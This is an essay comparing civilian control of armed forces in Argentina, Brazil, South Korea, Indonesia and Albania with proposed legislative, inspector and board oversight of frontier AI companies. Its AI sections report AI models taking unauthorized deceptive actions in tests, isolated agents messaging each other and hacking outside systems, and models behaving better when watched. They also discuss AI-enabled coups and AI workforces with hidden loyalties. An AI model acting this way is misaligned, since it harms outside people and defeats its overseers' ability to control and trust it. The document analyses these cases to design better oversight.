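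Promotions work similarly. The services propose names, and civilian offices check each officer for corruption, human rights abuses and conduct toward women. A bad report from any of these offices blocks the promotion, and Congress must also approve the highest ranks. Senior officers told Battaglino and Pion-Berlin that civilians sometimes overrode their technical advice for political reasons, for example when the ministry cancelled exercises with the United States in favor of exercises with Latin American countries. Losing that advice is a real drawback, but choosing military partners is an elected government's job.

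Argentina never built a career civil service for defense. Its experts come from universities and political parties, and many leave when the government changes. Politicians have also weakened the system. *Civil-Military Relations and Military Missions in Contemporary Latin America* examines two setbacks between 2011 and 2016, when governments gave one army officer unusual influence over defense and used troops against drug trafficking. It attributes both to civilian leaders' short-term political aims.

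The biggest change came in November 2025, when President Javier Milei named the head of the army, Lieutenant General Carlos Presti, as defense minister. The Buenos Aires Times' *Milei puts military back in charge of defence* (2025) reported that every minister since 1983 had been a civilian. Agustín Rossi, a former defense minister, objected that the appointment tied the armed forces to the government's fate (Buenos Aires Times). The Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei’s new defense minister has stirred human rights groups and the army* reported that some senior officers were uneasy too. Presti was still in the post in September 2026 (Perfil's *No es en contra de nadie, sino a favor de una solución* (2026)). The decrees did not stop the appointment because they regulate the ministry's work and leave the choice of minister to the president.

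### Brazil's ministry and the 2022 coup plot

Brazil's generals left power in 1985 largely on their own terms, protected by an amnesty. Each service kept its own seat in the cabinet until 1999, when President Fernando Henrique Cardoso replaced the military ministers with a single civilian defense minister. But officers continued to run most of the new ministry. In his chapter on the ministry, "One Step Forward, Three Steps Back", Alves Pimenta attributes this partly to politicians, who took little interest in defense and left control mainly to the military. In 2018 a general became minister, and President Jair Bolsonaro appointed three more.

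After losing the October 2022 election, Bolsonaro discussed a decree to stay in power with military leaders. The heads of the army and air force later testified that they had refused to take part. In September 2025 a Supreme Court panel convicted Bolsonaro of attempting a coup and sentenced him to 27 years and three months in prison. It also convicted a former head of the navy and three retired generals, two of whom, Walter Braga Netto and Paulo Sérgio Nogueira, had been defense ministers.

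Two of the people responsible for civilian control of Brazil's armed forces had joined a plot to overturn an election. The defense ministry was no safeguard, and the plot failed largely because two commanders refused to cooperate. The convictions may deter the next group of officers more than any reorganization would, since Brazil had never jailed generals for attempting a coup, but they do not supply the ministry with trained civilians. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva had already appointed a civilian minister, José Múcio, in January 2023.

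### Six hours of martial law in South Korea

In 1993 South Korean President Kim Young-sam purged a secret faction of officers that had dominated the army, and civilians governed without interruption afterward. But every defense minister since 1961 had been a current or former officer. *The fulcrum of democratic civilian control* noted in 2022 that the defense ministry employed many civilians, but officers kept a controlling influence over its key policy bureaus.

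At about 10:30 p.m. on December 3, 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. His defense minister, a retired general, had recommended it. A military decree banned political activity, and special forces landed at the National Assembly. The constitution requires a president to end martial law if a majority of the assembly demands it, so lawmakers rushed to the building, some climbing its fence, while their staff blocked the doors with furniture. By around 1 a.m., 190 of the 300 members had got in, and all of them voted to end martial law. Yoon lifted it before dawn.

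Some officers helped by not fully carrying out their orders. The special forces commander testified that Yoon ordered him to drag lawmakers out and that he did not pass the order on. A colonel in the capital's defense command told reinforcements to wait at a bridge. In Feaver's terms this was shirking, because the officers disobeyed the elected president, but the constitution required them to do so. An oversight system that only made soldiers obey the president would have made the night more dangerous.

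The assembly impeached Yoon, and the Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025. A Seoul court sentenced him to life in prison in February 2026 for leading an insurrection. His successor, Lee Jae-myung, appointed Ahn Gyu-back, a longtime member of the assembly's defense committee, as the first civilian defense minister in 64 years.

South Korea's Defense Counterintelligence Command, a military security service, may be hard to reform. It allegedly sent teams to arrest politicians during the martial law attempt. An earlier government dissolved its predecessor in 2018 after another plan for martial law was discovered, but the smaller organization that replaced it kept much of the same work. In January 2026 an advisory panel recommended dissolving the command and dividing its duties among several bodies. This seems more promising than replacing it with another single organization, provided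 that the new bodies do not all answer to the same general.

### Indonesia's 2025 military law

Under President Suharto, who ruled for three decades, Indonesian military officers held seats in parliament and jobs throughout the government. After Suharto's fall in 1998, reformers separated the police from the army and ended the military's reserved seats. A 2004 law allowed active officers to work in only ten civilian agencies.

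In March 2025 parliament raised that number to 14, despite street protests. The additions included the attorney general's office, where officers could now help decide whom to prosecute. Supporters pointed out that the law still required officers to leave the military before taking other civilian jobs. President Prabowo Subianto, a former special forces general and once Suharto's son-in-law, backed the change.

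Serra cites three questions from the scholar Louis Goodman for deciding whether soldiers should take on a civilian task: will they crowd out civilians, gain privileges they then defend, or neglect national defense? Posting officers to a prosecutor's office does badly on at least the first two. The Indonesian military's "growing assertiveness" outside defense predates the new law and was already the subject of a chapter in Bruneau and Croissant's 2019 book. Elected politicians voted for the law without soldiers having to force them.

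### NATO conditions and outside advice

When communist governments fell in Eastern Europe, NATO told countries hoping to join that it would look for democratic control of their armed forces. It could not tell them exactly what that meant, because its own members did things so differently. According to Lunn (2023), in *Ensuring Democratic Control of Armed Forces*, one participant joked that whenever they came close to agreeing on criteria, a member "has to leave the room". The discussions did produce five broad elements:

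- laws that divide authority over the forces
- a ministry with both civilians and officers, under a civilian minister
- effective parliamentary oversight
- openness, including active news media
- armed forces "at ease with their role in society"

An inspector could check the first two conditions within a week, but would struggle to judge whether an army is at ease. Vague conditions let countries adapt the advice to their own circumstances, but they also let a government satisfy NATO with a new law and a civilian minister.

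According to Born, Caparini and Fluri in *Security Sector Reform and Democracy in Transitional Societies*, the prospect of joining NATO and the European Union gave reform a substantial push. But the absence of coups had little to do with NATO, because communist parties had kept firm control of their armies and the risk was already low. The shortage of civilian expertise was harder to fix and persisted after a decade of reform.

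Switzerland and about 30 other countries backed the creation of DCAF, the Geneva research center, in 2000 to provide advice. By mid-2002 it had supported or started more than a hundred seminars, publications and other projects, but that count doesn't show whether they worked. The existence of a model law, which a parliament can copy, doesn't show that oversight works either. In 2001 an assembly of legislators from former Soviet states, including Russia, adopted a model law on parliamentary oversight of the military, but Russia's armed forces kept considerable autonomy.

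### Albania and civilian micromanagement

Albania, which joined NATO in 2009, may have too much of the wrong kind of civilian control. Neziri argues in *Democratic Control and Management System in the Armed Forces* that it has turned into "civilian micromanaging". Until 2007 the chief of the general staff could appoint officers up to lieutenant colonel, and the head of a service up to captain. In 2008 the defense minister took over all appointments. The ministry also holds back part of the money for new equipment and spends it itself, so the same officials approve the budget, carry it out and check it.

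Neziri lists some damaging results. Senior posts have stayed empty for two or three years, and army officers have commanded the navy. Some officers won court cases over unfair dismissal, but the ministry paid them to stay at home instead of giving them work. Meanwhile, a 2014 law removed parliament's right to approve the defense budget separately.

Neziri is a retired colonel, and his main proposal would return power to officers. Much of his evidence about the consequences comes from opinion surveys, which cannot show that the ministry's methods caused the army's problems. His distinction between civilian and democratic control is still useful. A minister who picks every captain has plenty of control, but no one outside the ministry can easily tell whether the minister chose them for merit or party loyalty.

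Argentina's ministry is also intrusive, since it checks promotions at every officer rank. But several offices must report on each candidate, and Congress reviews the most senior candidates. Albania would gain more from a similar procedure, and from a parliament that examines appointments and spending, than from giving generals back control of officers' careers.

### What makes the institutions work

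Bruneau and Croissant's book divides civilian control into five areas that can be used to compare countries: who may hold political office, general public policy, internal security, national defense, and the organization of the military. Indonesia's 2025 law is a step back in public policy and internal security, even though the army has not claimed the right to choose the president. Scholars still do not agree on a definition of civilian control, so any single score for a country would hide a lot of judgment.

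Most legislatures are weak overseers of defense, and new democracies that copy them will get committees that can hold hearings but lack the staff to check the answers. Neziri's table of defense committees in 16 NATO members lists 40 members and four assisting staff for Spain, 30 and three for Poland, 50 and one for Greece, and 30 and eight for Germany.

Trained civilians mattered in every country that built an effective defence ministry. They also need secure jobs, which Argentina has never given them. Control over careers matters because officers will take a minister seriously if the minister can affect their next post, but the minister also needs supervision, as Albania's experience shows. Political will probably matters most, but it is the weakest explanation because we usually infer it from the fact that leaders carried out the reform.

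It is also hard to tell how much the reforms achieved. Governments tend to attempt them when the military is already weak, after a lost war, a failed coup or the fall of a hated ruler. An army that weak might have stayed out of politics anyway. Comparing reformed countries with unreformed ones therefore makes the reforms look more effective than they were.

Argentina's army was weak throughout the 1990s, yet its defense ministry shrank, so a weak military does not produce a civilian ministry by itself. The Kirchners' reforms can explain who writes Argentina's defense plans, but they can't explain why the uprisings stopped, because the last one came in December 1990, about 15 years before the Kirchners rebuilt the ministry.

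## Which military designs could serve public oversight of AI developers

Like generals and ministers, leaders of AI projects might control a force strong enough to overpower outside checks. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power, including in an established democracy. They think the most likely plotters are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials.

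Coups have always needed many people to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. Two commanders refused in Brazil in 2022, and a South Korean colonel told reinforcements to wait at a bridge. An AI workforce could be loyal to a single leader, or have secret loyalties that outsiders struggle to detect. If such systems did the planning and hacking, there might be nobody who could disobey. Overseers would have to notice the danger while a company was still building and testing the systems.

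### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

AI developers resemble armies in the ways that make oversight difficult. A few insiders know what the newest models can do, and they have good reasons to keep some of it secret. But few developers work at the frontier, so a government can easily tell which ones to watch.

An army belongs to the state, which pays its officers and can dismiss them, whereas AI companies choose their own leaders, raise their own money and have legal rights against the state. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if a business refuses to let them in, a protection that barracks do not have.

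AI also changes much faster than the Pentagon can plan and budget a weapons program. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) expects an AI capability that is expensive today to cost about a tenth as much within a year. An overseer's knowledge also goes out of date quickly. Someone who left an AI company two years ago may know little about its current models, whereas a retired colonel can still explain how a battalion works. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the top models and handle an encryption crisis.

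The largest difference between overseeing armed forces and overseeing AI developers is that the government may abuse the technology. Military oversight mostly tries to make armed forces obey elected leaders, but an AI company that obeyed a president's every order could be more dangerous than one that refused some of them. An overseer who answers only to the president can therefore address only part of the problem.

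### Rules in force in December 2026

| Measure | Main content | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Large developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar plans, incident reports within 72 hours, and a new state oversight office | Signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 |
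| EU AI Act, rules for the largest models | Developers must test models, reduce serious risks and report incidents | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| US federal review | Developers may submit models up to 30 days before release | Voluntary and unpublished |
| White House Accord | Outside evaluators and board oversight | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 |
| Manchester Compact | Human control of AI, disclosure of risks and independent checks | British proposal for the G20 in 2027 |

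California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, while the EU can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. If a violation had a one-in-ten chance of drawing the maximum fine, it would cost a developer with a turnover of $50 billion an average of $100,000 in California and $150 million in the EU.

State AI laws may not last. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in a database of AI laws, describes a White House proposal to override them without creating a new regulator. The proposal had not become law by July 2026.

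The federal review began with an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, less than two weeks after postponing a similar one (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). The NSA's director decides which models the order covers and may classify the tests used to decide. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that officials agreed on the details with leading companies in August but did not plan to publish them. The review appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download.

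The review may be less voluntary than it looks. VandeHei reported in December that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, and compared the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime". In October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" that includes the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

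The accord came out of a White House meeting in September with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Trump called the one-page text "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), but it has no legal force.

Government institutes, including the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute, also test models, mostly with the developers' cooperation. In July 2026, the British institute found that two models it was testing had taken 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, such as sending deceptive emails. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off some safeguards, so the test that revealed this dangerous behavior also exposed outsiders to it.

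The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has opened an inquiry under its existing power over unfair or deceptive business practices. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents. That power is better suited to cases where a company misleads its customers than to cases where it is building something dangerous in private.

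### Secret weaknesses in encryption

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. In a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies said they had found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, promptly told the US government, and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They said the public faced no immediate threat, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

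Withholding the methods is easy to defend because attackers could use them before banks and hospitals had changed their systems. But the public then has to trust the companies and the government about how large the threat is and how promptly the companies reported it. VandeHei reported that private talks had been going on since the summer and that the administration had asked the companies to pause this work, though it was unclear whether all of them did. The NSA also has a conflict of interest because it both protects American communications and breaks foreign codes, so it could benefit from a weakness that nobody else knows about.

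An earlier discovery was much easier to check. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method that no real system yet depended on. HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew their proposal the next day, according to The Hacker News (2026).

In December, outsiders had only official statements to go on. On December 2, the NSA announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting encryption now in use (PBS News, *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems*, 2026). The agency wanted faster upgrades, but that same day it joined a statement denying any "immediate and widespread threat". These messages left even cybersecurity experts struggling to judge the danger (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, *The world is not ending*, 2026).

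Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, The Record reported in December 2026. That is useful evidence, but the agency is part of an allied government and had been briefed by the American one. The intelligence committees in Congress have clearances but probably few staff who could check an attack on a cipher. The 21 members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group include some of the world's best-known cryptographers, but they serve in a personal capacity and have no legal right to see anything. They formed the group in late November amid rumors about AI and encryption (Otto, 2026, *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*). The companies' statement does not mention the group.

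Outside experts could test some claims without learning the method. Many encryption systems use a pair of keys, one public and one secret. The experts could create a new pair, give the company only the public key and ask it to work out the secret one. Success would show that the attack works. If a full attack needed too much computing power, the company could try it on shorter keys, though the experts would then learn less about the keys people use. If a claim couldn't be tested this way, somebody would have to read the proof. A computer can check each step of a proof, but an expert must still check that it proves the right thing.

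Even a successful test could not show when each company made its discovery, or whether anyone had exploited it. To find that out, somebody would need to read internal records and question employees.

### A cleared group of legislators

Congress could create a small bipartisan group to receive such secrets. A law would have to require companies and agencies to notify the group within days of certain discoveries, such as a flaw in widely used encryption or a model that can evade its developer's controls. Without that requirement, committees could still subpoena private companies, but they would first have to know what to ask for. The law would also have to give the group access to documents, its own technical staff and a way to take disputes to the full chamber.

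In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) recommend more briefings and hearings on threats from AI. These would help legislators understand the subject but would not give them a right to hear about a particular discovery.

In the encryption case, a cleared group could have asked the NSA last summer whether it was using the weaknesses. It could also have obtained clearances for a few outside cryptographers to run the key test. Such a group matters most when the executive is a party to the secret, because it would then be the only overseer outside both the companies and the administration.

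Without engineers, the group's members would be as helpless as Senator Jay Rockefeller was over surveillance in 2003, yet the administration could tell the public that Congress knew. Briefing only one party, as happened in 2025, would also make the group useless.

### An inspector with a right of entry

A public inspector would need the power to enter offices and data centers, read records, question staff and test models, including those a company uses only internally. The law would have to define which companies it covers and what inspectors may look at, partly to satisfy the courts' rules on warrants. It should apply to the whole company rather than to particular models, an approach Ball favors because developers change their models almost weekly, so a rule written for one kind of model soon fails to cover the next.

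Wasil and colleagues suggest resident inspectors like those at American nuclear plants. In an essay of November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested that Congress consider evaluators based inside AI companies, independent audits, and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. VandeHei and Allen (2026) describe the essay in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. The EU comes closest to having an inspector, since its AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents and access to a model, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it.

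Short visits would probably miss a lot, as Major General Donald Ryder's tour of Iraqi prisons did. An AI model may also behave better when watched, and Wasil and colleagues describe a scenario in which a model recognizes that it is being tested. A resident inspector could compare test results with months of records of the model's everyday work, where good behavior would be harder to fake. But inspectors who work beside the same people for years may start to sympathize with them, so the law should require inspectors to rotate regularly between companies.

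The inspector's independence from the president is harder to secure, especially since *Trump v. Slaughter*. A legal duty to publish on fixed dates would give some protection, as it seems to have done for the report on the war with Iran. On encryption, an inspector could have published how long each company waited to tell the government about its findings and how many people had access to them, without revealing the methods.

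Which agency houses the inspector also matters. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wants AI oversight in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned", as Nolan reported. The NSA has more expertise, so a civilian agency would need to borrow some NSA staff at first. That seems worth doing to get an overseer that can publish most of its work.

### Reports on a schedule

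California already requires large developers to publish a report before they release a new frontier model. Normally every three months, they must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The public does not see these summaries. Amodei wants Congress to consider making risk assessments mandatory nationwide.

The California law probably did not require either company to report the encryption weaknesses as an incident. Its definition of an incident covers events such as deaths caused by a model, or injuries caused by the theft of a model or loss of control over it. It does not clearly cover a dangerous discovery that has not yet hurt anyone. A better law would name some discoveries that developers must report.

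A report can contain the right information and still fail, as the letters to Congress about troops in Niger did. AI companies could satisfy a reporting law with hundreds of pages that nobody reads. A better law would require a few figures that readers can compare between companies and over time: the number of serious security incidents, how many days passed between discovering and reporting each one, and how many of the outside evaluators' recommendations the company has carried out.

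Someone must also check the figures, because a false report can look fully compliant, as Australian special forces' reports from Afghanistan did. An inspector could pick incidents at random from a company's internal records and see whether they appear in its reports. Auditors do a similar check when they compare the radios in a warehouse with the inventory list, and the list with the radios.

### A channel outside the company

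Insiders made the decisive discovery in most of the military scandals examined earlier, and AI employees seem to be in a similar position. Basu cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. According to VandeHei and Allen, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe that their most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely.

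A law giving these employees somewhere to report problems would have to forbid reprisals, override confidentiality agreements, and let a cleared official receive trade secrets and demand documents from the company. California's law protects employees who report catastrophic dangers to state or federal authorities, but only if their job involves managing the risk of serious incidents. An engineer on another team who found the same problem would have to rely on more general laws.

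Wasil and colleagues propose a hotline staffed by AI experts and regular government interviews with employees at leading developers. The interviews seem the better idea. If an official speaks to everyone on a team every few months, managers cannot easily tell who raised a problem, and employees do not have to decide to become whistleblowers. A hotline is still useful for emergencies between interviews.

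Formal protection may not be enough, as Joseph Darby learned when the defense secretary named him on television. A reporting channel also fails if the only person who receives complaints does not want to hear them, as Canada's ombudsman found in 2018. If an employee of an AI company wanted to report a secret arrangement between the company and the White House, an inspector in the executive branch might not want to hear it. The law should therefore let employees choose between that inspector and the cleared group in Congress.

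### Licenses, contracts and computing power

None of these overseers could threaten to cut an AI company's budget, because the company's money comes from investors and customers. A license would be the strongest substitute. Amodei has suggested giving the government authority to block training or releases. But officials may hesitate to ban a model over a late report, much as Congress hesitates to cut the whole defense budget over a failed audit. Smaller penalties, such as rising fines or a limit on how many people may use a model, would be more credible.

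Government contracts give officials less influence over AI developers than one might expect. Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Department of Defense was worth up to $200 million, while the company later hoped for a valuation of more than $2 trillion, about ten thousand times as much.

The government can do more damage by excluding a company. In a dispute in early 2026, Anthropic wanted to keep limits on the use of its models for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions. After they failed to agree, the Pentagon treated Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, according to *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026). Such a label can discourage other military contractors from using a company's products. Anthropic challenged it in court.

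Wei and Shu see a problem for the military in this dispute, because an unelected supplier that can change, restrict or withdraw a model can influence military decisions. They recommend that armed forces use models they can easily replace and keep the final decision with authorized people. But a government that can easily replace a supplier can also ignore one that refuses to help it spy on its own citizens. Forethought also recommends buying AI for critical systems from several independent providers, partly so that one company's hidden loyalties could not compromise all of those systems.

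In the dispute, the government used its buying power to loosen a developer's limits rather than to impose safety rules. Congress could write conditions for AI purchases into law so that a defense secretary could not drop them in private negotiations. These could include inspections for any company that sells AI to the government and a ban on certain kinds of surveillance.

Controlling access to computing power may give governments more influence, because training the most advanced models takes huge data centers. A law could forbid data center operators to rent more than a set amount of computing power to a developer that refuses inspection. But if Ball is right about falling costs, a rule aimed at $1 billion training runs would have to cover $100 million runs a year later to catch the same capability. Limits on computing power could delay the spread of a dangerous capability but would not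 contain it for long.

### Capture, leaks and political control

The case for public oversight rests partly on the companies' own warnings. In late November 2026, OpenAI's co-founders called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, and Amodei argued that only a law could make every company comply. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to competitors. Eleven weeks after Amodei first called for limits in September, VandeHei and Allen reported "no new laws, no real enforcement".

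David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can afford the fixed costs of audits and start-ups cannot. He has a point, because only a handful of companies took part when officials drew up the federal review, and smaller developers told Nolan they feared that customers would prefer "government-approved" models. California's law partly addresses this by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. But a small company can also release a dangerous model, so a fair law would need to exempt small companies from paperwork and still subject them to emergency powers.

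Ball proposes that the government authorize several private overseers instead of a central regulator, which he thinks would adapt too slowly. Developers who chose to join would get protection from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Competition among the overseers might produce better methods of inspection, but it might also reward lenient inspectors. The military services' inspectors already show the weakness of an overseer who depends on the person being inspected. Ball includes safeguards against leniency, but because joining is voluntary, the most reckless developer could stay out.

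Leaks are a serious risk, since intelligence officials feared that China could steal the companies' work on encryption. Overseers could also be tempted to profit from what they learn. Bitcoin plunged and cybersecurity companies' shares soared during the week of warnings, so anyone who knew in advance could have made a lot of money. A law should ban overseers from trading on what they learn and limit how many of them see dangerous methods. Most oversight does not require access to those methods. For example, an inspector can check whether a company reported promptly by looking at dates and emails.

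Political control is the hardest problem. A president who can block AI models could favor friendly companies, punish critics or demand special access. Secrecy makes this worse because voters cannot tell a sensible safety measure from a political favor. Because the president can now dismiss FTC commissioners, the agency's inquiry raises the same doubt, even if its investigators are acting properly.

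One remedy would let an agency block a model for a few weeks, then require it to persuade a judge to extend the ban. The agency would have to give its reasons to the company and to a bipartisan group with security clearances, and later publish as much as it safely could. A judge might know little about AI, and some emergencies would last longer than a few weeks. But if this rule had existed in 2026, members of both parties would have known which models the administration had blocked, and why.

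## Which military designs could serve the boards of AI companies

Congress may need years to pass such laws, but the directors of an AI company could adopt several of the same designs at their next meeting. Directors also have powers over the company that legislators lack. They can dismiss a chief executive rather than only question one, read internal records without a subpoena, and stop a project the same day.

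The boards' main weakness is that they depend on managers for information. Most directors work part-time and read mainly what executives choose to show them. They may also owe loyalty to shareholders, who can profit from a risk that everyone else bears. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh profits against a public mission and the interests of people the company affects. But Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that this legal form does not make directors accountable to the public. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over how directors balance these interests.

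### Who can stop a model at three companies

Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the OpenAI company and can remove them. On safety and security, the directors must consider only the company's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity, not shareholders' profits. The Foundation's safety committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.

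Chief executive Sam Altman or a designee normally decides whether a model is safe to release, according to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026). The committee can step in, but most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) required at least two Foundation directors who do not sit on that board. The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical campaign page, counts exactly two out of 11: Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. OpenAI confidentially submitted a draft securities filing in June, according to Wehner's *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (2026).

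Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, so more of its structure is public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect a majority of its directors. The seven co-founders hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, including the choice of the remaining directors. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that this share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

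The Trust can also lose its majority when a seat is vacant. It may fill four of the seven board seats, but one of the four was empty shortly before the share sale, as the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) pointed out. That left three directors on each side, and the chief executive could break a tie. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board has a safety and risk committee, which had two members in October. But a law professor who spoke to Stokel-Walker had seen no explicit rule requiring the board to decide whether to release a dangerous model.

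Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet and has no comparable foundation or trust above it. It says that a Responsibility and Safety Council, co-chaired by its chief operating officer, reviews projects, and that another council, led by its co-founder Shane Legg, considers extreme risks from future systems. These councils know the work well, but their leaders are executives of the organization they review, much like a base inspector who works for the local commander. DeepMind's founders sought more legal independence from Google for years, until Google ended the talks in 2021.

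### OpenAI's board in November 2023

On November 17, 2023, the board of the OpenAI nonprofit dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board clearly had the legal right to do so, because investors had no vote. But nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to Fortune (2026). Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

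Fortune mentions reports that safety concerns were part of the reason for Altman's firing. A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarized in March 2024, instead found that the cause was a breakdown in trust. It also found that the directors had acted within their authority but in a hurry, without making a full inquiry, letting Altman respond or warning important partners.

The directors had no investigators to build a case and no permanent successor ready. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. The employees also had money at stake, since many were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. A company's staff can resign together, whereas a defense secretary who fires a general can normally count on the next general to take over and the troops to stay.

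Perhaps the directors were wrong about Altman, and the revolt corrected their mistake. Even then, a proper investigation might have stopped them from dismissing him. If they were right, written evidence might have persuaded some of the staff.

### An inspector and a staff for directors

OpenAI's safety committee now has clearer powers and has used them. Kolter testified in a 2026 trial that the committee had formally asked for two models to be delayed and had met no resistance. But its power over releases does little to address a danger that arises during testing, as one did that summer.

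According to a timeline by Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart began exchanging messages on May 12. On June 27, staff linked suspicious activity to a test but advised that there was no need to stop the test. The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and testing resumed on July 7. Some of them then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI took a week to realize that its models were responsible, and told the public on July 21, ten weeks after the first messages. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the safety committee heard about the earlier warnings.

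An internal inspector could have informed the committee about the June 2026 test. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett 2023) draws on a standard model of corporate risk management with three lines. The first line is the managers who run the work, the second is specialists in risk and compliance, and the third is internal auditors, who tell the board whether the first two are doing their jobs. An auditor could have asked who had the authority to stop the test and why the monitoring software was not running on it.

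Schuett warns that senior managers can capture internal auditors, and the military record suggests some protections against this. Only the independent directors should be able to remove the inspector, by a vote and with written reasons. Similarly, the Postal Service's inspector general can be removed only if seven governors agree. The inspector should have a separate budget and send reports to all independent directors at once. Executives could add comments to the reports but not edit them. The directors should learn of a serious incident within a day.

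*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) discusses questions such as how often to audit and whether to use employees or outsiders. Employees know the systems better, but outsiders have less to lose by displeasing an executive. A small permanent office that hires outside specialists would probably work best. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot that began in November 2026 with four outside organizations, including the evaluators METR and Apollo Research. The pilot is a promising source of expertise, but a company can end a pilot more easily than it can abolish an office protected by its bylaws.

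Directors also need a few engineers and a lawyer of their own to read the inspector's reports and question management. OpenAI must already give its Foundation the staff and resources the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides if the two disagree. Yet *Not For Private Gain* found no public evidence that the Foundation had anyone dedicated to overseeing the company.

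This staff should get notice before managers reorganize a safety team, so that directors don't have to rely on press reports to find out whether the team still exists. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a dispute over whether, in July 2026, OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team remains.

### A budget for computing power

Congress lets the Pentagon move small sums freely but expects it to ask before moving large ones. A board could treat computing power the same way. Each quarter, directors would approve a plan dividing it among training, experiments, safety research, internal use and customers. The company would notify the directors' staff and the inspector of any project that used more than 1 percent of a month's computing power. A project that used more than 5 percent would need the safety committee's approval. Percentages are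 better than dollar limits, which would go out of date as costs fell.

Without such a rule, directors could easily overlook a dangerous project. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, so a $300 million training run would be less than 0.04 percent of the total.

A company can make this rule harder to break than the Pentagon's custom of waiting for approval. It can build the rule into the scheduler, the software that assigns work to chips. The scheduler would stop any project at the 5 percent limit unless the directors' staff had entered an approval code.

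### Waiting periods and complaints

A former executive may have to judge his or her own decisions, or those of friends. When OpenAI set up its safety committee in May 2024, Altman was a member, and he stayed until that September. The ten-year wait for retired generals who want to be defense secretary would be too long for AI, where knowledge goes out of date quickly. A wait of two or three years would be more sensible, and the former executive should also have sold any shares in the company.

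A complaints officer would give employees someone to go to besides their manager or the legal department, whose job is to defend the company. The officer should report to the independent directors, answer complaints within a fixed time and look for similar complaints from different teams. Protection for employees who complain must cover their shares as well as their jobs. Until May 2024, departing employees could lose shares they had already earned under OpenAI's exit agreements if they criticized the company. Employees should also remain free to go to the authorities, because the directors may be part of the problem.

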